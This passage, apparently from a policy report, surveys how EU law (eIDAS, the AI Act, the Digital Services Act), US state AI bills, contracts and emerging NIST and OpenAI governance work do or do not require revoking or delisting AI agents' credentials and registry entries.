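The European Union's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification comes closest to a duty to publish revocations. It covers "qualified" certificates, which only supervised providers may issue. A provider that decides to revoke one must publish the new status within 24 hours of receiving the request. This rule would help with an agent whose company signs contracts using a qualified certificate, but it would not cover an ordinary ANS identity certificate or a NANDA certification. A day is also very slow for an agent, though providers can act sooner.

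The same law requires web browser makers to recognise qualified website certificates. They may refuse one as a precaution only if they have well-founded security concerns, which they must report to the authorities. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate provider's approval in place, it can ask the browser maker to end the refusal. This is a rare legal check on a client maker's power to reject a certificate, and critics feared that it would make browsers slower to stop trusting a compromised certificate authority.

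Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system that doesn't meet the Act's requirements will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the duty will cover some agents but not most purchasing or translation agents. A registry that lists the agent has no matching duty to delist it.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives registries a reason to delist agents, though it doesn't directly order them to. A company that stores information for its users can be liable for illegal content that it knows about and doesn't promptly remove. A registry that stores agents' descriptions probably counts as such a company, though no court seems to have decided this. The Act also guards against wrongful removal. Companies must give users reasons for removing their content, and larger platforms must also offer a free complaint process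 and suspend people who keep sending plainly unfounded reports.

US rules on AI mostly concern the companies that develop models. CPO Magazine reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed bills requiring developers to have risk frameworks, and that the Illinois bill also requires them to report critical safety failures within 72 hours. Neither requirement obliges a developer to revoke a particular agent's credential. A company still has a financial reason to revoke it, since it may have to honour the agent's deals.

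Contracts can provide some of the missing oversight. ICANN binds registrars by contract, and browsers can stop trusting certificate authorities that ignore the industry's revocation deadlines, as they did with Entrust. An agent registry could write similar terms for its issuers, with a deadline for acting on a report and a penalty for missing it.

Governments are still working out who should be responsible. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, a notice from 2 November 2026, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects for future work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that run models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Neither list includes credential issuers or registries, although they would have to act when an operator is dishonest or can't be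 found.
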